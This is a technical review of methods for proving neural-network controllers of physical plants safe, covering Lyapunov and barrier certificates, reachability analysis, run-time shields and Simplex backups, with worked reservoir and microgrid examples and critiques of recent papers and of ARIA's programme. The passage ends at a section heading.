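The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to control problems and compares it with dReal, a general-purpose solver that works with intervals. On problems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN finished in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The paper attributes the difference to tighter bounds and to a scheme that avoids repeating the verification each time the region under test changes.

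The same methods apply to networks that solve power-flow problems. Grid operators must match generation to demand without overloading any line, and a trained network can imitate the optimisation program that does this. A useful guarantee bounds the worst overload for any demand within a stated range. Suppose a town draws $d$ megawatts, between 0 and 100. A local generator supplies part of it, and a line rated at 60 MW brings in the rest. The trained network sets the generator to $\mathrm{relu}(d - 50)$. Interval bounds give a maximum line flow of 100 MW, because they combine full demand with an idle generator. Splitting at $d = 50$ gives a flow of $d$ below the split and 50 MW above it, so the line never carries more than 50 MW.

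This is easy because the flow is a linear function of demand and generation, so the verifier can treat it as one more layer of the network. Engineers often use a linear approximation for larger grids too. The full alternating-current equations contain products of voltages and sines of their angles, which the verifier must also bound. Larger grids also have more inputs. With uncertain demand at 33 nodes, halving each demand range once would create about 8.6 billion boxes, which is a good reason to split on neurons instead.

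### Certificates for the closed loop

A bound on a single command is enough to prove the reservoir safe only because the earlier calculation found an invariant set. Most plants have no known invariant set, so the proof has to cover the closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the network receives next.

Suppose training has produced this small controller for the reservoir:

$$u = \mathrm{relu}(3.5 - 0.5x) - \mathrm{relu}(1.5 - 0.5x).$$

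It runs the pump at full power below 3 metres, switches it off above 7 metres and sets the pump rate to $3.5 - 0.5x$ in between. If demand holds steady at 1 metre an hour, the level settles at 5 metres.

A Lyapunov function proves this kind of convergence. It assigns a number to every state, like height on a hillside, and the controller must always move the state downhill. In an invariant set $S$ around a target $x^*$, a continuous function $V$ has to satisfy

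$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(f(x, \pi(x))) < V(x) \ \text{ for every other } x \in S.$$

In continuous time, the last condition becomes $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) < 0$, where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the target, and a valid Lyapunov function proves that $S$ lies inside it.

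For the reservoir, $V(x) = (x-5)^2$ works. The distance from the target halves every hour between 3 and 7 metres, and shrinks by a metre an hour outside that band. So $V$ falls from every level in $[1, 9]$ except 5.

Varying demand violates the condition, because an hour of high demand pushes the level away from 5 even if it starts there. The distance still shrinks whenever it exceeds 1 metre, so a level outside the band from 4 to 6 moves toward it. Proofs for real plants often guarantee only that the state approaches a small set around the target, and it may keep moving inside that set.

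A barrier certificate proves safety directly and doesn't require convergence. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, describe it as a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. In its basic form, there must be numbers $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$ such that

$$B(x) \le \gamma \ \text{ for } x \in X_0, \qquad B(x) \ge \eta \ \text{ for unsafe } x,$$

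$$B(x) \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ B(f(x, \pi(x), w)) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

The value of $B$ starts at or below $\delta$, no step can raise it above $\delta$, and every unsafe state has a value above $\delta$. One choice for the reservoir is $B(x) = |x - 5|$ with $\gamma = \delta = 3$ and $\eta = 4$. A level that starts between 2 and 8 then stays in that range under any demand between 0.5 and 1.5, at least 1 unit from the limits of 1 and 9.

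Alavi and colleagues cite the standard theorem that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate, possibly of a slightly more general form that looks several steps ahead. A failed search is therefore little evidence that the system is unsafe, since a certificate may exist outside the family of functions that the software searched.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and computes the set of states the plant could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. It does not need a certificate function. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses this method. If none of the computed sets touches the unsafe set within a given number of steps, the controller is safe for that long. If a new set fits inside the previous one, the computation can stop, because the plant cannot reach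 any new states after that and the result holds for all time.

The sets usually can't be computed exactly. Kresse and colleagues note that for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide safety in every case. Their software therefore encloses each set in boxes that are slightly too large. A controller that passes this test is safe in the model, but one that fails may also be safe.

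The reservoir shows how easily interval arithmetic can raise a false alarm. Suppose the level starts between 3 and 7 metres. In each step, the pump adds between 0 and 2 metres and the town draws between 0.5 and 1.5, so plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 1.5 to 8.5 for the next level. Another step gives 0 to 10, which includes both overflow and an empty tank. The alarm is false because the calculation pairs a level of 7 with full pumping, but the controller switches the pump off at 7.

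Cutting the range into four pieces a metre wide fixes this. In the piece from 6 to 7, the pump adds at most 0.5, so the next level lies between 4.5 and 7. The piece from 3 to 4 leads to levels between 3 and 5.5, and the middle pieces lead to levels between 3.5 and 6.5. All of these levels lie within $[3, 7]$, so the level never leaves that range.

Kresse and colleagues also compute a tube, a set containing every state the plant passes through between two controller updates. A tube for the reservoir would have included the dip to 0.17 metres that an hourly model leaves out.

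### How a learner and a checker find a certificate

Writing a certificate by hand is practical for one tank but rarely for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so researchers usually train the certificate too. In this process, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, a checker searches for states where the certificate's conditions fail, and those states become new training data.

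Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, give a full version of the loop:

1. They train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function $V$. The Lyapunov network starts out as an approximate bowl shape. The training penalises every sampled state where $V$ is too small or falls too slowly.
2. A cheap search then looks for trouble. It starts from many states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. States that break a condition join the training data, and training resumes.
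3. When the cheap search finds nothing more, dReal takes over. It divides the whole region into boxes and bounds both conditions on each box with interval arithmetic. A box either passes or gets divided again.
4. If a box has shrunk below a set tolerance and still doesn't pass, dReal returns it as a possible counterexample. Hu and colleagues sample states around it and go back to training.
5. Close to the target, $V$ and its rate of change both approach zero, so intervals there always include zero and dReal can't certify them. The method cuts out a small ball around the target and proves convergence inside it with a linear approximation of the closed loop.

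The search for violations takes little compute and accounts for most of the improvement in the networks, but it can't replace the formal checker. Li and colleagues tested this on a cart balancing a pole. After the first stage of training, every simulated run of the controller converged to the target, but the search still found violations, and formal verification failed in every attempt. After a second stage of training on counterexamples, verification succeeded in every attempt.

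A violation of this kind means the certificate is wrong. The controller may still be safe, as the simulated runs suggest it was here, but its safety is not proven until a certificate holds for it.

Hu and colleagues tested their method in simulation on an iron ball that an electromagnet holds in the air, a system with three state variables. The controller and the Lyapunov function each had one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The proof covers a region where the gap is within 1.5 millimetres of its 7-millimetre target, with similar limits on magnetic flux and momentum.

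### Proofs for a microgrid and other test systems

Frequency control is the closest this work has come to a power grid. When load suddenly exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops within seconds. Wind turbines can help by briefly drawing on the energy in their spinning rotors. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to set how much extra power a turbine should supply (*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, 2026). They computed near-optimal responses to many sample disturbances and trained the network to reproduce them. They used a neural network because a linear controller could learn the response to one disturbance but not to disturbances of different sizes.

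Kamal and colleagues prove stability without splitting into cases. The output of an activation function such as tanh lies between zero and its input, so each neuron acts like an amplifier with a gain between 0 and 1. They look for a matrix $P$ such that $V(x) = x^\top P x$ falls at every step for all gains within these bounds. This condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle well. Training alternates between making the network imitate the examples and keeping it compatible with a valid $P$.

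The approach is elegant, but the proof covers much less than the title suggests. It applies to a linear four-state model of one diesel generator and one wind turbine. It proves stability but not safety, because the frequency could still fall below the required 59.5 hertz before settling.

The evidence for that limit comes from simulation. In a detailed model of a 33-node microgrid, a sudden shortfall of 0.75 MW lowered the frequency to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and about 59.5 with it. In the four-variable model, some runs went slightly below the limit because the neural network didn't copy its examples perfectly. Kamal and colleagues argue that protective relays would not react to such short dips, and that a designer could set a stricter limit to leave room for error. Both points are reasonable, but neither proves that the limit holds. Kamal and colleagues didn't test the controller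 on hardware, and they don't report the size of the neural network, the certified region or the computing time.

The Lyapunov proofs by Kamal, Li and Hu and their colleagues also cover only what happens after a disturbance ends, which means that the set $W$ in the general guarantee contains only zero. Hu and colleagues allow for noise in the data they use to identify the model, but not for disturbances during operation. A proof of this kind may be enough for a drone that has to recover from a gust. Demand on a grid or a reservoir never stops changing, so an operator needs a proof that holds during the disturbance.

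Li and colleagues give the clearest picture of how cost rises with the number of state variables:

| Test system | State variables | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and similar | 2 | Lyapunov conditions proved throughout, except near the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Lyapunov conditions proved throughout, except near the target | 21 hours |
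| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | One set proved invariant | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; more than a million simulated runs converged | |

Verification took about 20,000 times as long with four state variables as with two. For the twelve-variable drone, every simulated run converged, but a longer search kept finding violations of the Lyapunov conditions even after extended training.

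Kresse and colleagues made verification much faster by restricting the controller. Their controller divides the state space into cells and issues one fixed command in each, so the verifier never has to bound a neural network's output over a continuous range. When verification fails, their software changes the commands in a few cells and tries again. In a cruise-control test with two state variables, it repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for all time, from starting states that covered about 96% of the safe region. This took 2 seconds on average when the software was given the states from which no control could keep the system safe, and 19 seconds when it wasn't. A comparable procedure for ReLU networks took about half an hour, though it also used a different repair method.

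Another of their tests, a simulated car, showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the samples missed a rare failure or the oversized boxes caused a false alarm. They changed 39 cells, and the controller then passed, after 42 seconds in total. That may be good enough for an operator, because a small change to commands the controller almost never issues does little harm and removes the possible violation.

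### What limits scale

Verification is difficult mainly because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The reservoir needed four boxes. Ten similar tanks would need $4^{10}$, about a million, and twenty would need about a trillion. A good verifier uses larger boxes where it can, but it still has to cover the whole space.

Looser bounds make this worse. Every network layer and time step loosens the bounds further, so the verifier has to use smaller boxes. Li and colleagues attribute their difficulties beyond four state variables mainly to the products in the continuous-time Lyapunov condition, which multiplies the slope of $V$ by the motion of the plant. Linear bounds on such products are loose. A computer 20,000 times faster would have let them handle only about two more state variables.

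Proofs can cover much larger systems when the plant has a helpful structure. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. It also requires that raising any state variable of an unsafe state never makes it safe. Under these conditions, the worst cases are at the corners of each box, and a limited number of checks along a boundary covers every case. The method needs only a simulator it can query, not equations, so the proof applies to the simulator. The number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of state variables.

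The reservoir with its small controller is monotone, since a higher level now never leads to a lower level an hour later. Overflow is the right kind of unsafe set, because any level above an unsafe one is also unsafe. For running low, the levels below an unsafe one are unsafe instead, but reversing the sign of the level turns this into the same problem. An engineer could therefore certify a fixed controller against each limit separately.

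Grid frequency is harder because when a generator speeds up, its governor closes the valve and cuts the power, so a higher value of one variable lowers another. The microgrid model of Kamal and colleagues contains this feedback, so it isn't monotone. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and that droop control in power systems can enforce monotonicity by design. But embedding tends to loosen the bounds, so a proof in the larger system may fail even if the controller is safe in the original.

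The other way to verify controllers for large systems is to simplify the system model, as the four-variable microgrid model does for a grid with 33 nodes. This makes verification easier, but the guarantee then depends more on the assumption that the model matches the real system. An engineer who can't verify the neural network at all can still use a shield to check each command at run time.

### What the verifier takes for granted

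Verification usually assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. Single precision, a common number format in neural network software, keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the processor adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Different chips and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different commands on different machines.

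Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier's bounds may be slightly too tight unless it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The deployed network may also compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. A margin allows for small rounding errors. If the verifier proves $y \le -0.001$ where the requirement is $y \le 0$, the requirement still holds with a rounding error of up to 0.001 in $y$.

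The solver's tolerance can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Hu and colleagues set dReal's tolerance to 0.0001. If dReal shrinks a box to that size and still can't verify it, it reports a violation.

A less obvious weakness is in the proof for the small ball around the target. It depends on the greatest curvature of the closed-loop equations inside the ball, which Hu and colleagues estimate by taking the largest value among many sampled points. The true maximum could be higher, so this step of the formal proof is only a statistical estimate. In the levitation test, the ball had a radius of 0.04 in scaled units, and the sampled curvature allowed a radius of up to 0.0617. The allowed radius is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the proof holds unless the true maximum is more than 54% above the largest sample. In another of their tests, the margin was a factor of eight. The conclusion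 is probably right in both cases.

Proofs can also go wrong before the solver runs. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods for learning Lyapunov functions handled the target state incorrectly. The controller didn't hold the plant still at the supposed target, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was unsound. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they first derived the tubes for their reachability analysis with help from generative AI and reviewed all AI-assisted work. An error in the tube formulas would invalidate every certificate that relies on them, even if the rest of the software worked correctly.

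Solvers are large programs, so they have bugs. As with the certificates that ARIA's programme aims to use, the best protection is to have a small, separate program check what the solver produces. If a solver bug produces a false proof, the checker rejects it and only time is lost, unless the checker also has a bug that lets it through. This works well for algebraic certificates such as the matrix $P$, which anyone can verify with a few lines of exact arithmetic. A branch-and-bound proof with millions of cases is much larger, but software can still record the cases and check them one by one.

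Finally, the verified network has to be the one that runs. Kamal and colleagues insert a deadband after their network, a rule that replaces any small command with zero, because the network otherwise sends the turbine small unwanted signals when nothing is wrong. Their stability proof leaves out both this rule and bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. A tanh or ReLU network without biases outputs exactly zero when all its inputs are zero, so the need for a deadband suggests that the simulated network may have had biases. The proof therefore covers a slightly different controller from the one simulated, though the practical effect is probably small.

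Repairs raise the same problem. Kresse and colleagues tried an existing repair method on a ReLU network, and the repair added 2,350 parameters. The verifier that had found the faults didn't support the repaired network's structure, so they could not certify the result. Their own controllers avoid most of these mismatches because each one can be represented exactly as a digital circuit of lookup tables and can run without floating-point multiplication.

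Ammann writes that a party who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question. A cryptographic fingerprint of the verified weights would let a regulator confirm that a utility had installed the right file. It would not show that the hardware does the arithmetic as the proof assumes, or that nobody had added a deadband.

### ARIA's change of course

Most of these proofs are for benchmark problems, and ARIA's programme was meant to apply the idea to real operations. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) set the goal of a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids. AI tools would have to improve on both the performance and robustness of existing operations, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

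ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams for a first phase of work on applications and announced a second phase of £8.4m for about a year later. According to Ammann, the programme reserved another £18m for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. In its call for the machine learning work, ARIA (2025) still listed energy and transport among the settings for demonstrations.

*ARIA SAGEflex*, an ARIA-backed project at Oxford, concerns coordinating many small users and producers of electricity at the edge of the grid. Several learned controllers trained together could do this, but according to the project's description, their lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting them.

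ARIA cut the machine-learning part first when it shifted to general proof tools in November 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams applying for the £18m. He now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary capabilities soon without a dedicated effort. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the proof tools.

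The programme, now under Ammann, then cancelled the second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. It again cited the pace of frontier AI. The original plan was to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, and it relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. AI progressed faster than ARIA had projected, which falsified that hypothesis. The programme also judged that the need for guaranteed tools was most acute and urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple added that feedback comes much faster in information technology, so the programme could have an effect sooner.

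ARIA's stated reasons do not include a failed attempt to prove a grid controller safe, so the cancellation is not evidence that such guarantees can't work. But the best-funded plan to try them on infrastructure ended before its main test. The first-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. Grid balancing is still listed as a possible application, but the funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them.

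## Checking a learned controller's actions at run time

A plant can have a proof of safety even if its neural controller is too large for any verifier. The proof then covers a shield, a component between the controller and the actuators. At each step the controller proposes a command, and the shield computes the command's possible effects on the plant. It passes the command on if every outcome is acceptable and replaces it otherwise. A very simple shield for the reservoir could just keep pump commands within the permitted range.

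Many shields replace a rejected command with one from a backup controller, a simpler controller that engineers have already proved safe. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller $\pi_b$ can keep the plant in the safe set $S$ forever. The shield then applies

$$u_k = \begin{cases} \pi(x_k) & \text{if } f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w) \in R \text{ for every } w \in W, \\ \pi_b(x_k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

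Suppose the plant starts in $R$. If the learned command passes, the shield has checked that the next state is in $R$. If the command fails, the backup acts instead, and the next state is in $R$ because the backup can continue from there. So the plant stays in $R$, where every state is safe. As with the reservoir, this holds for any learned controller, including one that keeps learning on site.

A run-time shield's safety guarantee depends on four conditions. The shield's model must cover everything the plant can do. The backup controller must be able to recover from every state the shield permits. The check must finish before the actuator's command is due. The plant must also have a safe fallback action, which is harder to find for a power grid than for a car.

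### The Simplex architecture

This design predates modern neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) sought a way for factories to install new control software without stopping production. They describe a line manager who refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had shut the process down. Their Simplex architecture lets new software run the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by to take over. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, they invited the audience to insert bugs into the running controller, and they report that the changes could improve its performance but not degrade it.

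Sha and colleagues call for a safety controller when the physical system is not fail-safe, meaning that a fault may cause damage rather than leave it in a harmless state. To protect the safety controller from timing faults, they suggest giving it higher priority than new software, which could get stuck in a loop and use up the processor time the safety controller needs.

Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) says Simplex is widely used in control and cites recent versions that treat both controllers as black boxes.

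### Why the backup can take over too late

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a popular switching rule does not guarantee safety. The rule is to simulate the learned controller a little way ahead and switch to the backup if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. Because of inertia and delays, a violation may already be unavoidable when the backup takes over.

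A generator that needs time to restart has the same problem. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) models a village grid with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. Each generator takes five minutes to cool down after a stop command and three to warm up after a start command.

Suppose the village draws 500 kW, the wind turbine supplies 150 kW, the battery is at its minimum charge, and each generator can supply 400 kW. The learned controller proposes stopping one generator to save fuel. The other generator and the wind turbine can supply 550 kW, so a simulation of the next minute shows no problem. If the wind then drops to nothing, the village is 100 kW short. Even at its emergency maximum of 440 kW, the remaining generator leaves the village 60 kW short. No controller can restart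 the stopped generator until it has cooled down, so the state just after the stop command was safe but not recoverable.

The shield therefore has to check that the next state is in $R$, not just in $S$. Miller and colleagues confirm that this rule is safe, but note that it can block harmless uses of the learned controller. A better controller might recover from some states that the backup cannot handle.

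### Shields from model checking

Software can also compute a shield without a hand-written backup. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the standard method, which needs a model with discrete time and a finite number of states. It treats control as a game against an environment that always picks the worst disturbance. Starting from the set $D_0$ of unsafe states, the software repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force trouble:

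$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{x : \text{for every } u \text{ there is a } w \in W \text{ with } f(x,u,w) \in D_i\}.$$

When the set stops growing, the states outside it form the winning region, which is the largest invariant set inside $S$. The shield permits any command that keeps the plant in this region whatever the environment does. It can either give the controller a list of permitted commands to choose from or replace any other command after the controller chooses it.

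The computing time is proportional to the number of states in the model, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in verification. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods handle billions of states. If each variable takes ten values, a billion states describe only nine variables. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety reduces the number of states, and the shield can often ignore much of what the controller needs to perform well.

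In some plants, no command is safe against every disturbance, for instance because any sensor may fail. A probabilistic shield for such a plant permits a command if choosing later commands carefully would keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Under this guarantee, the total probability of failure can still exceed the threshold. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the controller chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one that fails 10% of the time, and the threshold is also 10%. The shield permits the risky action at every step because its check leaves out the risks already taken, and the controller could still choose only safe actions afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

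Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, divides a total risk allowance among the steps so that the individual risks $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. This makes the limit on each step very strict. Split evenly, a 1% risk over a year of hourly decisions allows a risk of about one in a million per decision.

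### Control barrier functions

For a plant with continuous states, a shield can use a control barrier function instead of a table of states. This is close to the barrier certificate for a fixed controller, but the shield uses it to decide which commands to permit. By convention the sign is also reversed, so $h(x)$ is negative in unsafe states and positive inside the safe region. If the state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$, the shield permits a command $u$ when

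$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) + \sigma(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. Deep inside the safe region $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose a voltage must stay below 494 volts. Let $h$ be the distance below that limit, and let $\sigma(h) = 10h$ per second be the fastest the voltage may rise. The voltage may then rise by up to 100 volts per second at 484 volts and up to 10 volts per second at 493 volts. At the limit, it may not rise.

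A common kind of shield applies the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. It makes small corrections near the boundary instead of switching abruptly to a backup. However, the function $h$ must leave at least one permitted command in every state, and proving this for actuators with limited power is as hard as finding an invariant set. Miller and colleagues add that such functions are hard to construct when engineers don't know the unsafe set in advance.

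Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, combined a barrier function with Simplex. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of 480 volts in a simulated microgrid. They proved the safety of the backup, a conventional droop controller, and did not try to verify the network, which had four hidden layers of 128 neurons.

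The network proposes a new command every 3.2 milliseconds. The shield predicts $h$ one period $\eta$ ahead with a Taylor series and subtracts a bound $\lambda(u)$ on the prediction error. It switches to the backup if

$$h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i - \lambda(u) \le 0,$$

where $h^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th time derivative of $h$. It also switches if the state might leave the region where the error bound is valid.

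To test whether the shield intervened too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that steadily raised the voltage. On average, the shield intervened after 127.4 steps, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2 steps. In 100 ordinary runs of each of three microgrid configurations, the shield never intervened, so the network stayed in control throughout. With only the solar unit connected, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller.

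The proof has a small gap because it treats the prediction for the end of each period as a lower bound for the whole period. The value of $h$ could dip below that prediction and recover in between, although a large dip within 3.2 milliseconds is unlikely. The shield's model also leaves out the dynamics of the transmission lines. In the configuration used for the switching test, the model's voltages differed from the detailed simulator's by at most 0.08% over 100 runs, while the shield switched on average 0.46% below the limit. That margin was probably enough, but the theorem does not account for model error.

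Commands in the experiment also arrived one period late, because the network ran on a computer off campus and each exchange with the simulator took 4.34 milliseconds. The shield ran inside the simulator, so it could check each late command against the current state. If it had run on the off-campus computer, it would have used an outdated state. A utility that runs its learned controller in the cloud should therefore keep the shield on site.

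### Justified Speculative Control

A shield's proof assumes that its model is correct, and some shields also check this assumption while the plant runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018) present one such shield, Justified Speculative Control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. They start with a controller that may choose among several actions at each step, and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every choice is safe for a plant described by differential equations. They then derive two run-time checks from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether a proposed action is one of those proven safe, and the model monitor checks whether the plant's last observed change fits the equations.

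As long as the observations fit, the learning algorithm may choose only proven actions. Once they stop fitting, it may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment behaves as the model describes, every state reached during learning is safe. The learned policy is safe under the same condition because it chooses only from actions proven safe. Their theorem does not show that a network would keep to those actions without the monitor. They extend the result to a policy taken out of the learning process, provided it has a fallback known to be safe.

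The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy did not crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while an ordinary policy crashed from 10,492. But the monitored policy braked so often that it lost the car ahead from 12,375 of those states and followed it properly from only 473. The ordinary policy followed it properly from 72.

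In another test, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the car two units closer to the one ahead, a jump the model did not allow for. After the same amount of training, the monitored policy crashed from five starting states. The guarantee no longer applied, but the method still avoided nearly all the crashes.

After a mismatch in a substation or waterworks, handing control to the backup and calling an operator would be safer than allowing any action. The rationale for allowing any action is that the proof no longer distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. But the mismatch might come from a broken sensor, and experimenting freely with breakers or chemical doses could make things much worse. Even with a backup, the model monitor reacts only after the plant has done something unexpected, so the plant needs enough safety margin to withstand the first deviation.

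### Finding a safe fallback for a grid

Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing as the fallback when a system leaves its winning region. A power grid has no equivalent, because people keep drawing electricity whatever the controller does.

Nekoei and colleagues tested some simple controllers on their village microgrid after removing the part of the shield that checks for upcoming shortages. One left the battery idle and never started or stopped a generator. Another kept trying to turn the generators off. Both sometimes left the village short of power, so neither inaction nor shutdown is a safe fallback on that microgrid.

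Large transmission grids have a similar problem. When a line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload one of them. Doing nothing leaves that line overloaded, but disconnecting it shifts its power to other lines, which may overload too. Independent protection devices will eventually disconnect an overloaded line, which protects the line but can leave customers without power.

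### Malik's shield for line overloads

In the preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) proposes a shield and tests it in Grid2Op, a grid control simulator. Malik writes that the design enforces safety constraints "as hard invariants, not learned approximations", which should prevent catastrophic failures even under conditions far from the training data. The constraint is that no line's loading may exceed 1, its thermal limit.

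The shield in Malik's preprint cannot guarantee that lines will never be overloaded. It simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would be overloaded. Malik includes disturbances such as line failures in the equation for the grid but leaves them out of the shield's check, so the shield tests one predicted state instead of every state the action could lead to. It also doesn't check whether the grid can recover from that state, so it can allow an action that causes an overload two steps later.

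The shield's fallback is also doubtful. The main text describes a search for the safe action closest to the rejected one, but according to the appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with no action. If a line failure has already caused an overload, taking no action leaves it in place.

Malik reports these averages, with each run limited to 200 steps:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
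|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced line outage (20 runs) | Unshielded | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Shielded | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical and shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Unshielded | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical and shielded | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

If the peak loading averaged 1.14, at least some runs exceeded the limit while the shield was active, so the limit was not a hard invariant. The grid survived about three times as long after an outage with the shield, which supports a claim of better performance in these tests but not a guarantee.

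The hierarchical controller, which chooses among broader goals for the grid, did much better, with an average peak of 0.85. But its shield intervened only about once in every four runs, so this result is probably due mostly to the learned policy. Malik doesn't report an outage test of the hierarchical policy without the shield, which could have shown whether that is true.

On the large grid, the unshielded policy also survived every step, and its average peak loading was only 0.01 higher than the full system's. Malik concludes that a single learned policy is insufficient for safety-critical grid control, but the large-grid results do not support this. The preprint also shows signs of haste. It gives the large grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, although a connected grid with 118 buses needs at least 117 lines. It also still contains a note about replacing the draft figures.

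Malik lists the one-step lookahead as a limitation and proposes longer predictions as future work, particularly for overloads that take time to spread. With longer predictions and a set of states proven to be recoverable, the shield could support a much stronger claim.

### A microgrid shield with stated assumptions

In the microgrid study, published in the peer-reviewed *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Nekoei and colleagues divide the constraints among several small shields. Some of the researchers work at the research institute of the utility Hydro-Québec. Each device has its own shield, another coordinates the two generators, and one at the top keeps supply equal to demand. Engineers can check each shield separately, which is easier than checking one large shield for everything.

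The top shield handles the restart problem. Before it accepts a command to start or stop a generator, it simulates the next nine minutes, one minute more than the longest time cooling and warming can block a generator. The simulation assumes that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, and that the learned controller drains the battery as fast as it can. It also assumes that the fallback requests more generation every minute after the first. If the simulation shows a shortage even with the emergency reserves in use, the shield replaces the command with the closest one that avoids the shortage.

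Nekoei and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning and tested it on 100 simulated days, using demand and wind records from real remote microgrids. The controller used 24% less fuel than a rule-based controller modelled on one in industrial use, with similar battery wear, and violated no constraints. Each step of the shield, including its simulations, took less than 0.05 seconds, well within the one minute between the controller's decisions.

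The guarantee assumes that every shield is correct and that the digital twins, the models that track and simulate each device, are accurate. In the experiment, the twins always had the exact state of the equipment, which Nekoei and colleagues consider realistic because precise sensors are available. The guarantee also assumes that demand and wind never change faster than they have in the past. The nine-minute simulation does not account for a generator failing to start, so a mechanical fault could still cut the power.

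The test days came from the same year of records as the training data, and the study describes no records covering a longer period. If the largest recorded rates of change also came from that year, the test days could not have exceeded them. The clean result is good evidence that the shield works as designed, but weak evidence of how it would perform in an unusually violent storm.

The fallback is more practical than Malik's. The generators always start and stop in a fixed order, so the existing rule-based controller can take over if necessary.

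### Controllers too large to verify

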